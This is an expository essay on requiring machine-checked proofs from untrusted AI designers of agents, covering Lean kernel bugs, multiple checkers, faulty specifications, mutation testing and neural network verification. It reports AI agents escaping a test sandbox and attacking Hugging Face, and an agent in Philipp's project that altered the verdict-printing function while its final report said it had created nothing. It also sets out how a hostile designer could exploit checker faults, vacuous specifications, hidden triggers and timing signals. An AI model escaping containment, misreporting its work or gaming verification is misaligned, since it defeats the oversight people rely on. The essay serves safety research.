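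A designer could also target the sandbox. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, recount how agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026. The agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out through one component that had limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off its usual safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents try to escape, but it shows that some are able to. To guard against such an escape, a receiver can run the designer's files on a separate computer with no network connection.

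### Checking with several kernels

The Lean project has responded mainly by making independent checking easier. A command introduced in October exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter setting adds four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might give a wrong answer without warning. Breitner counts 36 Lean checkers in a public collection.

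Proof checkers have been run on a very large proof, the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced on 20 November. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results from the same day. The proof had 175,187 modules and took up 62 gigabytes when exported. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and a recent version of con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean at first accepted all but five modules, and accepted those too after Sutherland raised its limit on computing steps.

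However, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. This was harmless, but such cases could help a hostile designer. Someone who often disregards a checker because it doesn't support a proof or runs out of time might also disregard the only checker that would have rejected a false proof. It is safer to decide in advance which checkers must accept a design's proof, and to make the designer rewrite any proof that one of them can't handle.

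In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that independent checkers help much. Writing two days after the Collatz bug was reported, Paulson knew of no case in which such a checker had caught a soundness error that the main kernel missed. Paulson also compared written-out proofs to a spare car that drivers tow everywhere and that breaks down when they need it. De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens this objection because nanoda caught every fault that Selsam found.

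Paulson's other criticism is more persuasive. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz fault was in the code for those rules. Systems such as HOL Light start from a much simpler logic and construct the same data types from it, outside the kernel, where a mistake can't make a false theorem provable. This is more work for the system's builders but leaves less code to trust. For anyone whose main concern is soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has itself been proved correct.

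These systems protect theorems with a special data type whose values only the kernel can create, so they don't need proof terms. But the code that builds a proof normally runs in the same program as the kernel, which is risky if a hostile designer wrote that code. A written-out proof can be checked on another machine. The best choice for an untrusted designer may therefore be a very simple logic with written-out proofs, as in the Metamath checker that Omohundro favours.

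### A kernel with a proof of its own

Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write code and proofs, but not the proof checker. Con-leche, a proof checker, breaks this rule because Claude wrote it, along with a proof that it is consistent, under close supervision by Breitner.

Breitner first tried a less ambitious approach. On 30 July, he asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. Every Lean expression e would stand for a set, written [e]. Whenever the checker concluded that e has type t, it would also prove that [e] is a member of [t], and whenever it replaced e with an equal expression e′, it would prove [e] = [e′]. This could show that a particular proof was good without showing that the checker was always right. The checker worked for a sizeable part of Lean's mathematics library, but the extra proofs made it too slow for practical use.

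Con-leche's proof covers every possible run in advance, so the checker does no extra work when it runs. Its theorem is about *environments*, which are collections of definitions, theorems and proofs:

Every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

A *model* assigns a set to each expression so that all the rules hold. In the model, a proof of a statement is a member of the statement's set. False is assigned the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can't accept a proof of False.

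The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every valid proof, but in practice con-leche checks all of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds with eight threads. It executes about 30 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Anyone who relies on con-leche still has to assume that:

- the set theory behind the model is consistent;
- the official Lean kernel was right to accept con-leche's own proof;
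- Lean's compiler and runtime, including its code for large numbers, run con-leche correctly;
- the computer works as expected.

The second assumption needs care because an AI wrote the proof. If a hostile AI had written con-leche, its proof might have exploited a fault in the official kernel. Having con-leche check its own proof would add little, since an unsound checker might accept it. Checking the proof with nanoda or another kernel that the AI had no part in writing would give better evidence.

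The third assumption led Breitner to make con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a compiler fault like the one Ilunga found could make the running program differ from the program in the proof. Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the Rust version refines con-leche's checking algorithm. According to de Moura, any remaining fault in con-leche is most likely in Lean's compiler or runtime, and Rust's are very unlikely to have the same fault. People who use both checkers therefore don't have to rely entirely on either compiler.

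### Why some assumption has to remain

The first assumption, that the set theory is consistent, stems from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, which states that no consistent formal system with checkable axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

Suppose a checker accepts every valid Lean proof, and Lean proves, without any extra assumption, that this checker never accepts a proof of False. Lean has then proved that it has no valid proof of False, which means that it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean can prove this only if it is inconsistent, so such a proof would be a reason to stop trusting Lean.

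A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. *CIC + EM $\vdash$ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) uses part of Lean's logic to prove that Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is consistent. But people who rely on that proof have to trust Lean's logic. Proving that Lean is consistent requires an even stronger system, so the last system in any chain of such proofs has no consistency proof from a stronger one.

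Many mathematicians already accept the remaining assumption. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who translated set theory into a type theory like Lean's and a version of that type theory back into set theory. The second translation requires extending set theory with axioms that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that for a large class of statements, including all those of ordinary arithmetic, Lean can prove a statement exactly when this extended set theory can. A designer that found a contradiction in Lean's logic, rather than a bug in its software, would therefore also have found one in a theory that mathematicians have studied for decades.

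For many safety properties, consistency is enough to make a proof trustworthy. Kang and Kim classify the safety of a program as a Π₁ statement, which is a claim that every case passes a check a computer can carry out. One example is the claim that no list of offers makes the purchasing agent overspend. If this were false, some list would make the agent overspend, and Lean could prove that by working through the agent's steps on that list. A proof that no such list exists would then contradict the first proof. So if Lean is consistent, it can't prove a false statement of this kind about the formal model.

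Some properties require more than consistency. The claim that an agent eventually answers every request, for example, is not a Π₁ statement, because no finite calculation shows that a program will never answer. A consistent system could in principle prove a false statement of this kind. Anyone relying on such proofs has to assume that the set theory is free of contradictions and proves only true statements about arithmetic.

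### What an attacker would now have to do

The Collatz episode is serious evidence against relying on a proof checker. The official kernel, Comparator and an outdated independent kernel all failed against a person using a 2026 AI model, and lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Kumar published the result, and the developers fixed the fault within an hour of the report. A hostile designer would have kept the fault secret and submitted an agent, and even a quick fix after its discovery would not help someone already running that agent.

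On the other hand, de Moura describes the fault as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic, and con-leche's proof is meant to rule out mistakes of this kind. A false proof now has to get past several quite different programs. De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to be finished within months, which would give Lean a third verified kernel.

How much protection this adds depends on how different the checkers are. Suppose each of five checkers has a 10 percent chance of containing a fault that the designer can find and use. If the faults are independent, the chance that all five checkers have one is 1 in 100,000. But real checkers share ideas and code. Con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm, and all the kernels depend on the same proof-export step. If every checker has a usable fault, the designer needs to find only one in each, and the Collatz proof shows that these faults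 can differ.

Pollack began a 1997 paper on believing machine-checked proofs by imagining being handed such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude has since written one. Pollack concluded that believing a machine-checked proof always requires some knowledge of the physical world, because a physical machine did the checking. Running proof-checking kernels on different kinds of processor would reduce the risk that a hardware fault causes a false proof to pass, but no theorem about a kernel can remove that risk.

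The people who receive the design have an important advantage because they can act first. They can choose a set of checkers, have the best available AI systems attack them for months, and fix the faults those systems find before the designer submits anything. They can also treat any disagreement between the checkers as a possible attack, and refuse to run the agent until they can explain the disagreement. These steps make an undetected fault much less likely if the attacking systems are about as capable as the designer. If the designer is far more capable, nobody can be sure that the attacking systems found every fault it could use.

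## Whether the theorem proved is the property wanted

Even with perfect proof checkers, people could accept a harmful agent because they asked for a proof of the wrong property. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026) warn mathematicians that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from some assumptions. The proved statement may not mean what its reader thinks.

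### Three faulty specifications

The purchasing agent's specification was {B ≥ 0} *loop* {spent ≤ B}. Small mistakes in a specification like this can let very bad agents through with valid proofs.

Suppose two people write the precondition together. One thinks of B in dollars and requires it to be at most 100, while the other thinks of it in cents and requires it to be at least 1,000. The precondition becomes 1,000 ≤ B ≤ 100, which no number satisfies. A Hoare triple covers only runs that start with the precondition true, and there are no such runs, so every program meets the specification. The designer can even use "0 = 1" as the loop invariant, because all three verification conditions are then true:

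1. If 1,000 ≤ B ≤ 100, then 0 = 1.
2. If 0 = 1 before a pass through the loop, then 0 = 1 after it.
3. If 0 = 1, then spent ≤ B.

A specification that is satisfied for a trivial reason like this is *vacuous*. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case from the benchmark FaithformBench. Researchers gave an AI translator the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). In the translator's Lean version, x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion follows from it by a valid proof.

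People can also define "spent" badly. Suppose it means the total of all prices at checkout. A free trial costs nothing at checkout but renews at 30 dollars a month. An agent that signs up for five such trials has spent 0 dollars by this definition, but a month later the family gets a bill for 150 dollars.

A third specification might count every payment correctly and still allow harmful conduct. Suppose the agent tells each seller how much money it has left, and the sellers raise their prices to match. The agent never exceeds its spending limit, so the theorem is true, but the family pays far too much.

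Demanding too little of the agent is more dangerous than demanding too much, because a bad design can pass. If people demand too much, the designer can't find a proof, and they lose a useful design but run nothing dangerous. Assuming too much, however, is more dangerous than assuming too little, because the more a specification assumes, the fewer situations the proof covers. People should therefore be most suspicious of long lists of assumptions and short lists of guarantees.

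### The choices left to the designer

Suppose the agent has 100 dollars and receives 20 offers to buy something for 5 dollars. It can't overspend whatever it does, so the specification allows all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of purchases. The proof gives no information about which one the agent will choose.

A proof requirement limits the designer to designs that meet the specification, but the designer still chooses among them. This choice is its *residual freedom*. A more capable designer can search the permitted designs more thoroughly for one that serves its own ends, and the requirement does not protect against harm that a permitted design can do.

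In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Tobias Philipp gives the example of a program that checks the answers of automatic solvers. Its specification requires that whenever the program accepts a proof, the formula has no solution. But a program that rejects valid proofs when it sees a secret trigger also meets this specification, as does one that copies its input to a hidden output channel. Philipp didn't build either backdoor, but the theorem doesn't rule them out. He concludes that only a review of the specification can deal with them, for instance by requiring a second theorem that the program accepts every valid proof.

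People can reduce the agent's remaining freedom by adding requirements. If the agent must buy every item it can afford in the order the offers arrive, only one combination of purchases is possible. But then people have made the purchasing decisions themselves, and badly. The usual reason to ask a capable AI for an agent is that nobody knows how to write down the best decisions. Even with this requirement, the agent could send coded signals through the timing of its purchases.

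### Four questions about a Lean proof

Mathematics provides good evidence about how often formal statements differ from what people wanted, because AI systems have recently written so many of them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, of which about 45 percent came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard responded on the Xena blog with four questions to ask before believing that a result is correct because Lean checked it. In slightly different words, they are:

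1. Does the Lean statement mean the same as the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three, but the kernel bugs of 2026 show that the fourth needs care. The first needs a reader who understands both statements.

Buzzard shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended one with a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and compiles. It is harmless as a goal because nobody can prove it, but if it were an assumption, a designer could use it to prove anything.

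In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but which isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, so this wasn't cheating. But a reader who knew only that the paper "came with a Lean proof" could easily have been misled.

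OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has a similar gap. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers, however, state that there are infinitely many.

The same mistake occurs in smaller projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* (2026) applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files on its own AI-written website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

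Sometimes the statement is too long to check easily. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

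That is good evidence against honest mistakes but poor evidence against a hostile designer. A theorem that every finite simple group is on a certain list is easier to prove if the definitions make the list too long. People who require a proof therefore need to check any definitions the designer writes, even if they write the final line of the specification themselves.

### Two disputes about the Navier–Stokes proof

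The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere. Hales notes that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that this can happen when an external force acts on the fluid.

Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that OpenAI's proof disappointed many experts, most of whom had been thinking about fluids with no external force. The official statement of the Clay problem, which Charles Fefferman wrote in 2000, allows a solution with a force, and OpenAI's proof uses a very contrived one. Less than two weeks after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that the method can't work without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago considers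 the Clay problem settled but the most important problem unsolved.

Here an AI clearly met a specification without giving people what they wanted. A leading expert had written the statement for other experts, with the clause about the force in plain sight, and they had 26 years to read it. Few of them had considered that solutions to the equations might blow up only with such a force. Even a short specification that many people have read can have an unwelcome solution that nobody notices until a capable AI finds it.

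The other dispute is about the Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) objects that the Lean proof doesn't follow the proof in OpenAI's paper. For example, OpenAI's paper controls m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean version uses m + 5, which gives a weaker result. For another estimate, about the effect of pressure, the Lean version reaches a different bound by a different argument.

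Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't confirm that proof. To show how this can happen, they use a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted that proof.

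The written argument matters less for a proof requirement than it does for mathematicians, who want to learn from it. People who receive an agent can rely on the theorem about its code and ignore the designer's plain-English account of how the proof works. But they mustn't rely on that account to understand what the agent does, because it could describe safeguards that appear nowhere in the theorem.

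Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether it has a faithful translation. A text might define n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every n, as x + y = n does with x = n and y = 0, then no such number exists and the text has no proper meaning. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean can still prove theorems about this "n".

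The impossibility result is about all possible texts, while people who set a proof requirement need only one specification and can rewrite any part that is unclear. Default values, such as Turner's answer of 0 for 0/0, are a more practical danger. If a function for looking up prices returns 0 for an item with no listed price, a purchasing agent can prove that the item fits any budget.

### Writing, reviewing and freezing the specification

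An obvious remedy is for people to write the specification themselves, since AI systems are still much better at writing formal statements that a computer accepts than ones with the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that got 89.5 percent of its graduate-level Lean statements to compile, but only 60.5 percent were faithful. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examines 14,934 automatically generated specifications that a verifier had accepted, and 25.7 percent placed no requirement on the program.

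Selecting specifications because they pass the verifier can make this worse. Houdini, one of the tools compared in *Spec-Harness*, removes only the candidate conditions that the verifier refutes. It had the highest verification success rates, 94 and 67 percent on two sets of tasks. But its specifications captured enough of the program's behaviour to meet the study's threshold on only 2 percent of tasks in one set and none in the other.

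An AI that sees the program first may also copy its faults into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests models on faulty programs and finds that such copying is uncommon but dangerous, because the verifier then accepts the faulty program. Moon and Varshney guarded against this by deriving the safety property without access to the code. People can guard against it too by finishing the specification before the designer starts.

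The formal model needs as much care as the property. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to model a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude's model closely resembled one from the original research paper on the method and had little to do with the program itself. Across leading AI systems, such models scored close to 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for matching the real code. If an AI designer supplies its own model of the agent, the proof may be about a different agent. People can avoid this by generating the model mechanically from the code, as Anthropic and Theorem did.

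AI can help people review a specification as well as write one. The tool in *claimcheck* (2026) has one model translate the formal statement back into plain English without seeing the original request. Another model then compares the translation with the request. This could catch a contract that a program can satisfy by always returning zero. But Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus also cite research in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

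Meta's translation of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows the risk of relying on AI review alone. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the Lean statements matched the textbooks. For one book, the project reported formalising 56 percent of the target statements, but a Lean user who looked through them couldn't find one without a fatal error.

Once people are satisfied with a specification, they have to stop the designer from changing it. Philipp's project froze each specification after review so that the AI agents writing the programs couldn't edit it. One specification, for a tool that checks part of a verifier's work, failed four of its six reviews, although the tool had reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer found a specially written input that got a false result through the whole system.

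When Philipp first tried three ways of editing a frozen specification, two succeeded because the protection covered file-editing tools but not ordinary system commands. After a repair, all three failed. The protection still ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable it might have succeeded. People who receive a design from an untrusted AI can avoid this problem by checking the proof against their own copy of the specification, as Comparator does.

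Freezing the definitions also keeps any mistakes in them. If nobody noticed that the definition of "spent" left out subscriptions, the designer can't correct it and can design an agent that exploits the omission.

### Testing the specification with bad agents

People can test a specification before anyone uses it by proving *sanity theorems*, simple facts that should be true if the specification means what they think. For the purchasing agent, trying to prove that B = 100 satisfies the precondition would immediately expose the mix-up between dollars and cents. They could also try to prove that an agent that spends 95 dollars on wanted items meets the specification, and that one that spends 105 doesn't.

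Another way to check a specification is to compare it with software that people already trust. Philipp's project had a formal definition of the correct answers to a certain kind of logic program. The definition gave the same answers as an established solver on all 958 small programs in the test. This works well when such software exists, but there may be none for a new kind of agent.

People can also submit deliberately bad agents and see whether the specification rejects them:

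| Bad agent | Does "spent ≤ B" reject it? | What people could add |
|---|---|---|
| Buys whenever it has spent less than B | Yes | Nothing |
| Never buys anything | No | It must buy a wanted item if it can afford it |
| Signs up for free trials that renew | No | "Spent" includes every future charge it agrees to |
| Tells sellers how much money it has left | No | It may send sellers only the order itself |

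Programmers call this *mutation testing* when a tool makes the bad versions automatically. *MutDafny* (2025) applies it to existing Dafny programs, whose specifications rejected 82 percent of the altered versions on average. The rest exposed five real weaknesses in the specifications. One was in the specification for a program that lists everything in one array that isn't in another. The specification required every listed item to be correct but didn't require the list to be complete, so an empty list was always a valid answer.

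The method takes some work because many altered programs are harmless. The MutDafny researchers examined 284 altered programs by hand and found that 157 did exactly the same as the original, while only 77 pointed to a weakness in the specification. *DafnyCert* (2026) reduces this work by searching for an input on which the original and altered programs behave differently. Any such input shows a choice that the specification leaves open, though people still have to decide whether the choice matters. *SpecRL* (2026) takes a simpler approach and scores a specification by the share of deliberately wrong answers it rejects.

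Philipp's results show that this kind of testing can reveal what a program's proof leaves out. Of 492 altered versions of verified code, the verifier rejected 396, or about 80 percent. Most of the others were harmless, but one version of a proof checker printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The verifier accepted this version because the theorem covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed. After Philipp's project extended the proof to the code that chooses the message, the verifier rejected this version and every similar one in the test.

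The tests can be vacuous too. Philipp added seven that could never fail, including one that compared a file with itself, and the project's automatic checks initially accepted them all.

All these methods are limited to the faults that people can think of or their tools can generate. Philipp first tried to get around this by telling AI agents to find their own ways to deceive the system, but they refused or stopped. One had already changed the function that prints the verdict, yet stated in its final report that it had created nothing. People who require proofs would want testers as inventive as the designer, and they may not have any they can trust.

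### Whether people can review an agent's specification

Supporters of proof requirements can fairly answer that reading a specification is still far less work than reading a program or its proof. The purchasing agent's spending limit takes one line, and even the long specifications behind the Signal proofs were tiny compared with the proofs. People can also reuse a specification for every agent that handles money, and correct it when someone finds a gap. Over time, a shared definition of "spent" could get the kind of scrutiny that mathematicians give Mathlib's definitions.

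This answer works best for properties such as spending limits and access to files, but even these require many decisions. Tolmach and Klaus point out that verifying a queue shared by several programs requires first deciding what order it must keep, which operations must not be interrupted, and whether the computer can run out of memory. An agent that uses dozens of tools would need many more such decisions, and a mistake in any of them could leave a gap for the designer to exploit.

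Other properties are too vague to write down. Keles compares software to a car. Engineers can define precisely what an engine should do, but no formula describes a comfortable seat. The closer software gets to its users, the more it resembles the seat. Much of what people want from an agent is like this, such as buying things the family will like or writing a tactful email. A longer specification doesn't solve the problem, because people don't agree on what it should contain.

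Keles would stop calling programs "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about them. People with a proof about the purchasing agent's budget would then describe it as one that never exceeds its spending limit. Anyone deciding whether to run it could see that nobody has proved anything about what it buys.

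## What can be proved about learned agents and their successors

The purchasing agent in the earlier examples is a loop of a few lines, and its proof follows them one by one. A designer may instead submit a trained neural network, whose decisions each depend on thousands or millions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. The network is still a fixed calculation, so people can state a property of it and demand a proof. But it contains no loop invariant or readable test to base the proof on, so the designer has to reason about the numbers directly.

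### Bounding a network's outputs

Most network verifiers try to prove that every input in some region leads to an output that meets some condition. The region contains too many inputs to test individually, so the verifier calculates limits that no output can exceed.

Suppose an agent bids in auctions and uses a tiny network to decide how many dollars to add to its bid. The input x is the change in the item's usual price since yesterday, which lies between −2 and 2 dollars. The network has two neurons, a and b, and an output y:

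```
a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, x − 1)
y = a − 2b
```

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.20 dollars.

The simplest method finds the range of each neuron separately. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This limit is correct but too high to prove the specification, because it combines a = 2, which requires x to be 2, with b = 0, which requires x to be at most 1.

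A better method keeps track of x by replacing each neuron with a straight line. Over this range, a is never above (x + 2)/2 and b is never below (x − 1)/4. Therefore

y ≤ (x + 2)/2 − 2(x − 1)/4 = 1.5.

That is closer but still too high, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases:

- If x is at most 1, then b = 0 and y = a, which is at most 1.
- If x is at least 1, then a = x and b = x − 1, so y = 2 − x, which is also at most 1.

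The agent therefore never adds more than a dollar. If the specification had set the limit at 90 cents, the verifier could have reported the counterexample x = 1, where y is 1.

Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct line below b, and 1/4 gives the lowest limit on y. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes and then splits cases as above. Each neuron of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good limits let the verifier dismiss huge groups of cases at once, but no known method is efficient for every network.

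### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 24 sets of problems in the main track, up from 16 sets the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The networks in 2026 had between 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while large language models have hundreds of billions.

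| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | Its advice obeys a stated rule throughout a range of flight conditions |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| Sentence filter for chatbots | 4,000 | It gives the right label throughout a region around a known sentence |
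| Image classifiers | Up to 138 million | Small changes to a particular image don't change its label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, built at Stony Brook University in two months using Claude Code, came second with 3,108. These scores partly reflect the choice of problems, since SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, settled 1,551.

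Most of the image properties concern tiny changes to a single picture, and even these can be hard to guarantee. One set used image classifiers trained to be provably robust. On a standard collection of small photographs, the most accurate classifier labelled 85 percent correctly, but a verifier could prove the label stable for only 60 percent when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. A slightly less accurate network labelled 84 percent correctly, and the verifier could prove the label stable for 66 percent.

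The sentence filter shows what such a theorem leaves out when an agent deals with language. One version is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the small verified network labels those numbers. For each known question, researchers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box containing the numbers for all of them. The proof covers everything in these boxes, but a new paraphrase may fall outside them, and nobody has verified the model that produces the numbers.

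The controllers are a better precedent for agents because the proof covers every state within the limits, not just those near a few examples. But each state consists of only two to six numbers, and the situation of an agent that reads emails can't be described that briefly.

Someone who receives a network from an untrusted designer would also have to trust the verifier, which is much larger than a proof checker. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

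Those proofs would need to cover rounding. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round at every step, so a network proved to stay just within a limit can exceed it when it runs. An honest developer can leave a small margin for this, but a hostile designer could look for a network in which rounding errors grow.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how well a network performs over all its inputs. They trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent.

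Each input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, so there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. With five numbers instead of four, there would be 64 times as many inputs.

Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the networks find the answer. A transformer gives each number in its input a weight, called *attention*. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and so almost 500 times as much as the number five below it. The network then copies the number with the most attention.

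They used this structure to reduce the number of cases. Suppose the input is 12, 7, 50, 20. They proved that the network must handle it correctly if it handles certain simpler inputs correctly. Those inputs keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20, and fill the other two places with copies of one number from the original, such as 12, 50, 12, 20. Checking all such inputs, with the numbers in the worst possible order, covers every input of length four. More approximations shortened the proof further.

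| Method | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third guarantees much less because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Each approximation leaves a small error with no pattern that anyone understands, so the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst way. If ten layers could each triple an error, the proof would have to allow for an error 59,000 times as large, even if the errors nearly always cancel in practice. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost no accuracy.

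A proof of average accuracy is also a poor guarantee against a hostile designer. A proof of 95.31 percent accuracy leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network might do anything, and a designer needs only one of them as a secret trigger. The same method can prove other properties that people can express as a score, but the proof would have to reach 100 percent to rule out a trigger.

Later work has extended the method and found another use for it. The transformers of Gross and colleagues lacked the layers that do much of the calculation in ordinary language models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains such layers in small networks that add numbers on a clock face, whereas earlier researchers had treated the layers as a black box or listed every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, because a more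 accurate explanation gives a better guarantee for the same amount of work. The aim of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is to give provable guarantees about automatically discovered circuits, which are the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour.

### A world model and a probability bound

All these theorems are about a network's outputs, but harm depends on what those outputs do in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues that Hatfield-Dodds criticised, would connect outputs to their effects with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the agent's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the agent meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues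 compare this to the standards for critical infrastructure, and want the developers of dangerous AI systems to be responsible for demonstrating safety.

Nobody can predict the world with certainty, so the theorem may instead prove a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme built on the proposal, gives the example of a limit on how much the agent may raise that probability compared with doing nothing. The world model can also give some probabilities as ranges, in which case the proof must hold for every value in those ranges.

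Suppose that in the world model for the purchasing agent, a bank charges twice for at most 1 payment in 1,000. If the agent's code guarantees that it makes no more than 20 payments, the probability of any double charge is at most 20 × 1/1,000, or 2 percent.

Systems that run indefinitely need a different kind of proof. Suppose an agent controls a tank whose pressure is equally likely to rise or fall by one unit at each step. The agent shuts the tank down safely at 0, and the tank bursts at 100. Let V be the pressure divided by 100. V is never negative, it equals 1 when the tank bursts, and its expected value after the next step is never higher than its current value. A standard theorem of probability then implies that the chance of V ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. If the pressure starts at 2, the tank has at most a 2 percent chance of ever bursting.

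V is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. For a complicated system, the designer can train a second neural network to serve as V. The receiver only needs to confirm that the one-step condition holds in every state, so they don't need to trust the training. Network verifiers already do a similar check for small controllers.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the British agency that funds Keystone, has committed £59 million to the programme, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, published in early 2024 under Dalrymple's direction, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, in areas such as energy grids, with mathematical guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would deploy an AI's work only if it came with such a guarantee. ARIA hoped this would help build an international consensus that people should use powerful AI only in this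 way.

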